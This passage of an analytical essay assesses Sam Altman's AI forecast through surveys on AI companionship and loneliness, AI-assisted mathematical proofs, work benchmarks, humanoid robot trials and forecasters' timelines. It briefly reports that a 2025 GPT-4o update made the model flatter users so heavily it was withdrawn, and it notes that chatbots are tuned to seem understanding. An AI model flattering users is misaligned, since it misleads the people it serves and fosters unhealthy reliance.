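Counting messages gives even lower figures. OpenAI's researchers reported in 2025 that 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned relationships and personal reflection. With about 2.5 billion messages sent a day, that was still almost 50 million daily.

People may also understate how much they use AI for companionship. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a survey of 1,131 Character.AI users, 244 of whom donated their chats. Just under 12% gave companionship as their main motive, but about half used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" for their chatbot, and more than 80% of the donated chat sessions revolved around emotional and social support. If users of ordinary assistants also understate this use, Pew's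 4% is too low.

### OpenAI and GPT-4o

OpenAI, Altman's company, became the largest supplier of AI companionship, though it had not set out to build a companion. GPT-4o, which it released in May 2024, was warm and talkative. An update in April 2025 made the model flatter users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In August, two months after Altman remarked that people care little about machines, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested that they had lost a friend, and OpenAI restored the old model for paying subscribers almost at once. Altman acknowledged that people were more attached to particular AI models than to earlier kinds of technology.

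In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. OpenAI added emotional reliance to its safety tests for new models. In February 2026 it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. OpenAI gave those users two weeks' notice, unlike Replika, whose users had faced a similar loss three years earlier.

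Altman announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults starting that December. OpenAI postponed the plan into 2026, and in March the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely. Users' behaviour has done more than any OpenAI product decision to bring Altman's companion forecast closer to coming true.

### Whether they relieve loneliness

Short experiments suggest that chatbots can make people less lonely. Researchers led by Julian De Freitas at Harvard Business School randomly assigned people to talk to an AI companion, talk to another person, watch videos or do nothing. Talking to the AI reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person, and more than watching videos. Because the assignment was random, the conversation probably caused the reduction. But the sessions lasted minutes, and a follow-up study lasted only a week, so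 these results cannot show what happens once the novelty wears off.

OpenAI and MIT ran a longer trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). For four weeks, 981 people used ChatGPT daily, randomly assigned to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. Voice seemed to help at first, but the advantage faded among heavy users. People assigned to personal conversation were slightly lonelier but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than those assigned to open-ended conversation. In every condition, people who used the chatbot more were lonelier, depended on it more and socialized less with other people.

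The last result is the least certain, though it attracted the most attention. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may have talked for longer. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT made people lonelier than they would otherwise have been.

Another study followed more than 2,000 adults for 12 months and found that chatbot use and loneliness predicted each other. Repeated surveys make it possible to ask which came first. In its simplest form, the analysis estimates

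later loneliness = a × earlier loneliness + b × earlier chatbot use

and then a second equation that predicts later chatbot use from the same two things. If b is above zero, heavier users became lonelier than their starting point would suggest. A link in both directions fits a vicious circle in which lonely people turn to chatbots and then become lonelier. It could also have a common cause: someone who moves to a new city may start chatting at once and feel the loneliness build over the following months. The order of events makes cause and effect more plausible than a single survey does, but only random assignment over a similar period could settle it.

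The Stanford study of Character.AI users covers only one point in time, but it suggests who is most at risk. Heavy users with few friends offline reported lower well-being, especially if they had come for companionship. Heavy users who found the activity meaningful or took pride in it reported higher well-being, so an average across all users would hide the difference.

American opinion is more negative than the evidence. In a June 2026 Pew survey, 39% of adults said chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for loneliness, and 19% said they do more to help (Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026)). The evidence so far supports the narrower view that a conversation with a chatbot can relieve loneliness for an evening and that heavy reliance is a warning sign in people with few friends.

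### Whether one-sided attachment is companionship

Some critics say "companion" is the wrong word, however people feel afterwards. Researchers at Brigham Young University's Wheatley Institute argue that interactions with AI "lack the essential reciprocal dynamic of a true relationship", as quoted in Utah Policy's *Secret Soulmates*. On this view, a companion has to care about the other person and have something at stake, and a program does neither. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) likewise calls these products counterfeit companionship. One person in the Elon survey made the same argument from experience, writing that AI is good at seeming to care but doesn't actually care.

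Other users in that survey disagreed. One wrote that "AI is my only real buddy that won't betray me", and another, isolated by poor health, relied on it for social contact. Of the group, 39% said AI understands them better than most people do, and 24% would greatly miss discussing personal matters with it. These answers are good evidence that users are attached to AI and get something from it, but weak evidence that it understands them, because the companies train and select replies to give that impression.

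The dispute is mainly about whether "companion" names a relationship or a role. Wealthy households once employed companions, whose job was to provide company whether or not they liked their employer. Altman uses the word in much the same way, listing companionship next to assembly-line work as something programs would come to do. His forecast therefore doesn't require reciprocity, though reciprocity matters a great deal to whether the outcome is good. Most of the companion users in Elon's survey did not see their chatbot as a companion even in this looser sense: 53% said it was not a friend, and only 11% would rather talk to AI than to friends or family.

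### What each reading gets so far

The weak reading is true, but it was true before Altman wrote, so it earns him nothing.

The middle reading is partly met. Millions of Americans use AI for company, and a third of the young people in Gallup's survey have done so. It is less certain that this is an ordinary habit, because most of the surveys measure any use in the past six months, or ever. No one has shown that AI companionship is profitable, either. Character.AI went bankrupt, and OpenAI does not report what it earns or spends on people who use ChatGPT for company. But companionship does not need to be profitable by itself for ChatGPT, because the same subscription also covers work and search. The middle reading therefore has a good chance of coming true by 2031.

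The forecast is far from coming true on the strong reading, in which most people with access have an AI companion. The share of American adults who have one would have to rise from between 4% and 8% to more than half in just over four years.

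## The longer claim that AI will do almost everything

The last step of Altman's forecast is very hard to prove wrong. It covers the decades after March 2031, so nothing that happens before then can refute it. It also has no end date, so if programs still cannot do most work in 2060, a defender can ask for another decade. Karpf, in *lets tap the brakes on this ai hype*, quoted the passage as an example of Silicon Valley's faith in Moore's law. He expected that faith to outlast the law itself, and a forecast with no end date makes such faith easy to keep.

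Altman did not define "almost everything", which could mean most kinds of task, most hours worked or most wages paid. "Do" is also ambiguous, because AI may be able to do a job that companies still pay people to do. The evidence differs so much between scientific discovery, screen-based work and physical work that a single verdict would be misleading.

### Scientific discovery

In mathematics and theoretical computer science, the discoveries that Altman expected in this last step have already arrived.

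On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it limits how far the prime numbers can stray from a smooth estimate. If P(x) is the number of primes up to x and li(x) is the estimate, the hypothesis implies that, for every x above 2,657,

|P(x) − li(x)| < √x · ln x / 25

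There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the formula's estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. Volunteers spent a day testing it, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof.

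Alpöge had a new idea that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the matching situation in the real problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). This much guidance was unusual. The journalist Konstantin Kakaes contrasted these months of guided work with the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt (summarized in Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

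People contributed much less to the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with n on-off switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. The task is to determine whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Trying every setting takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. Researchers had found faster methods, but their running times still grew exponentially, and the hypothesis was that any method's would. In October 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disproved it with algorithms whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential in n.

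Anthropic (2026) reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that an internal Claude model found the core of the company's algorithm on October 16 with "no human input". Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. OpenAI asked a computer scientist at MIT to lead the work of checking and explaining its version, and he recruited the two researchers who had proposed the hypothesis in 1999. One of them, Russell Impagliazzo, called the first draft completely unreadable, according to 许 (2026) in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, and the team wrote a clearer one before publication.

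In late November OpenAI solved what Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimization (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*). One concerns linear programming, which means finding the best plan when the goal and all the limits are linear, such as the cheapest diet that contains enough of each nutrient. The number of arithmetic steps in OpenAI's algorithm depends only on how many variables and limits there are, while in earlier efficient methods it could also grow with the number of digits in the data.

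The other result is a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The possible plans in a linear program form a many-sided shape, and the widely used simplex method moves along its edges from corner to corner until it reaches the best plan. The conjecture was that a reasonably short path always exists. Because it is false, no rule for choosing the next corner can make the simplex method fast on every problem. OpenAI has not disclosed what it asked the model to do or how much its researchers steered it, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*.

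All this came while factory robots were still on trial, so Altman had the order wrong. Read literally, his forecast also had the date wrong, because it placed discoveries after 2031. But he erred by being too cautious, and early success should not count against a forecast of what AI would eventually do.

It is less clear how far these results go towards "new scientific discoveries". Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that about half of new mathematics papers now disclose some AI contribution, which meets the middle reading's test of routine use in that field. But human understanding has not kept up. One specialist said of Alpöge's outline, "The only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization." OpenAI described its own October manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

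The results also don't necessarily have practical uses. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (rules). The observable universe contains roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms, so the algorithm will never save time in practice.

Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case, because a computer can easily check a proof. A model can make thousands of bad attempts and keep the one that works. A new drug has to be tested in laboratories and on patients, and each failure takes months. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, raises the possibility that models able to solve the hardest mathematical problems will still struggle to plan a wedding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, expects the methods to carry over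 to anything "you can definitely test", which he thinks includes improving AI itself. The two views are compatible, because planning a wedding is not a task whose results can be definitely tested in advance.

### Screen-based work

Two tests use real paid work. One is OpenAI's GDPval, published in September 2025, which covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and financial analysts. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks from their own jobs, such as writing a legal brief or making an engineering drawing. Each task takes an expert about seven hours on average. Other professionals compared the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. Work by the best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert's about 48% of the time. Three months later OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2.

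The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published in October 2025, produced very different results. It consists of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and game development. The average project had taken a person about 29 hours. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work, and the best agent passed on only 2.5% of projects.

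The gap comes mainly from the kind of work tested. A GDPval task is well specified and comes with the files it needs. A freelance project has many parts that must fit together, and one corrupted file or missing scene can make the whole project fail. Both sets of scores are about a year old, and models have improved considerably since, so the scores are better treated as minimums than as current limits.

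A simple calculation shows why a success rate does not translate directly into a share of work. Suppose a task takes a person T hours, checking the AI's attempt takes c hours, and the AI succeeds with probability p. If the person redoes every failure from scratch, the expected time is

c + (1 − p) × T

This is less than T only when p is greater than c/T. If checking takes one hour on a seven-hour task, the AI saves time when it succeeds more than 14% of the time, and a 48% success rate cuts the expected time to about 4.6 hours. With an hour of checking on a 29-hour freelance project, the AI must succeed more than about 3.4% of the time to save time, so an agent that succeeds 2.5% of the time makes the work slightly slower. Lean cuts c almost to zero for mathematical proofs, which helps explain why AI can be so productive there with a low success rate.

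Even when AI saves time, the worker may keep the job. In the seven-hour example, a person still spends more than four hours checking and redoing work. The employer may use the saved time to cut staff or to take on more work, and many jobs also involve meeting clients or taking legal responsibility for the result. People may also choose not to automate something. Reece quotes Altman and Pachocki as saying that automating everything would be "unfulfilling" and "dangerous".

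The labour data show small effects so far. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, or roughly 0.3% of the around 1.7 million people US employers lay off or dismiss in an ordinary month. The count depends on what companies announce. Some may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and others may stop hiring, which the count would not include. Goldman also estimated that building data centres has added 319,000 construction jobs above trend.

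Call centres show a clearer decline. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, reported in October 2026 that worldwide call-centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, which followed more than a decade of growth. The decline coincided with the spread of chatbots, but that does not prove chatbots caused it. Answering customers is among the easier office jobs to automate, so a fall of this size in almost three years is a long way from AI doing almost everything. US unemployment was 4.0% in November.

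### Physical work

Factories are easier for robots than most other workplaces because engineers control the lighting, the parts and the layout. "Almost everything" also includes cleaning houses, repairing pipes and lifting patients, where every site is different.

In September 2026, Figure, the humanoid maker that works with BMW, tested its robots in 30 homes they had not been trained in. They completed 56% of whole tasks. Without the company's data on human behaviour, they completed 9%.

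Whole tasks are a demanding measure because one mistake anywhere causes a failure. If a task had ten steps and the robot were equally reliable at each, a 56% success rate on the whole task would require about 94% per step, and 9% would require about 79%. The human data would then have cut errors per step from roughly one in five to one in 18. That is a big improvement, but a robot that leaves nearly half its chores unfinished still needs someone at home to watch it. The company ran these trials itself, and they do not show the robot's running costs or how it would cope with months in the same household.

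### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to get computers to adult level on intelligence tests or at draughts (checkers) than to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. The idea that what is easy for people can be hard for machines, and the reverse, became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that sight and movement have evolved in animals over hundreds of millions of years, so people use them without noticing how difficult they are. Abstract reasoning is so recent that people are not very good at it, and they find it hard.

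The paradox fits the events of 2026 well. A program helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis before any robot could reliably tidy an unfamiliar kitchen. The paradox also fits the start of Altman's sequence, which puts legal and medical advice before assembly work, but not the end, which puts discovery last. He seems to have ranked mental work by how hard people find it.

But the paradox is weak as a general law. Recognising faces is an ancient skill that people find effortless, and computers mastered it years before they could write a decent essay. Researchers also have little reason to study tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hopeless for both, so the cases they do study make the pattern look stronger than it is.

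Training data and automatic checking explain the order better. Language models learned from an enormous stock of existing text, and Lean can check their proofs automatically. There is no comparable stock of recorded hand movements, and robots practise slowly in the real world and break things. Figure's home trials support this explanation, because the success rate rose about sixfold when the company added data on human behaviour. Moravec may still be right about why robots need the data, since they have to learn in a few years what people partly inherit. But if a lack of data is the main obstacle, robots could catch up at physical work faster than the paradox suggests, at least where touch matters little.

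### What other forecasters expect

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

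Those dates are 19 and 16 years after the 2031 horizon, which fits Altman's "decades" reasonably well for screen-based work. The match is loose because the institute's milestone requires AI to beat top professionals in every such occupation, which is stricter than his forecast, but leaves out physical work, which is more lenient. The medians also exclude the possibility that AI doesn't reach the milestone this century.

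Forecasters' recent record suggests that these dates are too late. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it by less. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

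Forecasters also expected the Riemann proof to come later than it did. Metaculus's forecast was about 2035 just before the announcement, down from the 2040s in July, Mowshowitz recounts. Superforecasters questioned by the Forecasting Research Institute had given a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of the year, Williams reports. The Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems, so their forecast has a Brier score of (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81.

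If the same bias affects the longer forecasts, AI could reach the institute's milestone in the 2030s, and Altman's "decades" would be too cautious for screen-based work. This is uncertain because Todd scored short-term forecasts, and a milestone covering every occupation depends on the one that is slowest to automate. He also found that company leaders, unlike everyone else, had been slightly too optimistic, which is a reason not to move Altman's own dates much earlier.

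Automating physical work also depends on how fast companies can build machines. Bank of America expects manufacturers to ship 1.2 million humanoid robots in 2030, or about one for every 3,000 workers in the world. The total shipped would pass a billion in about 2039 if shipments kept doubling every year after 2030, or around 2050 if they grew by 30% a year.
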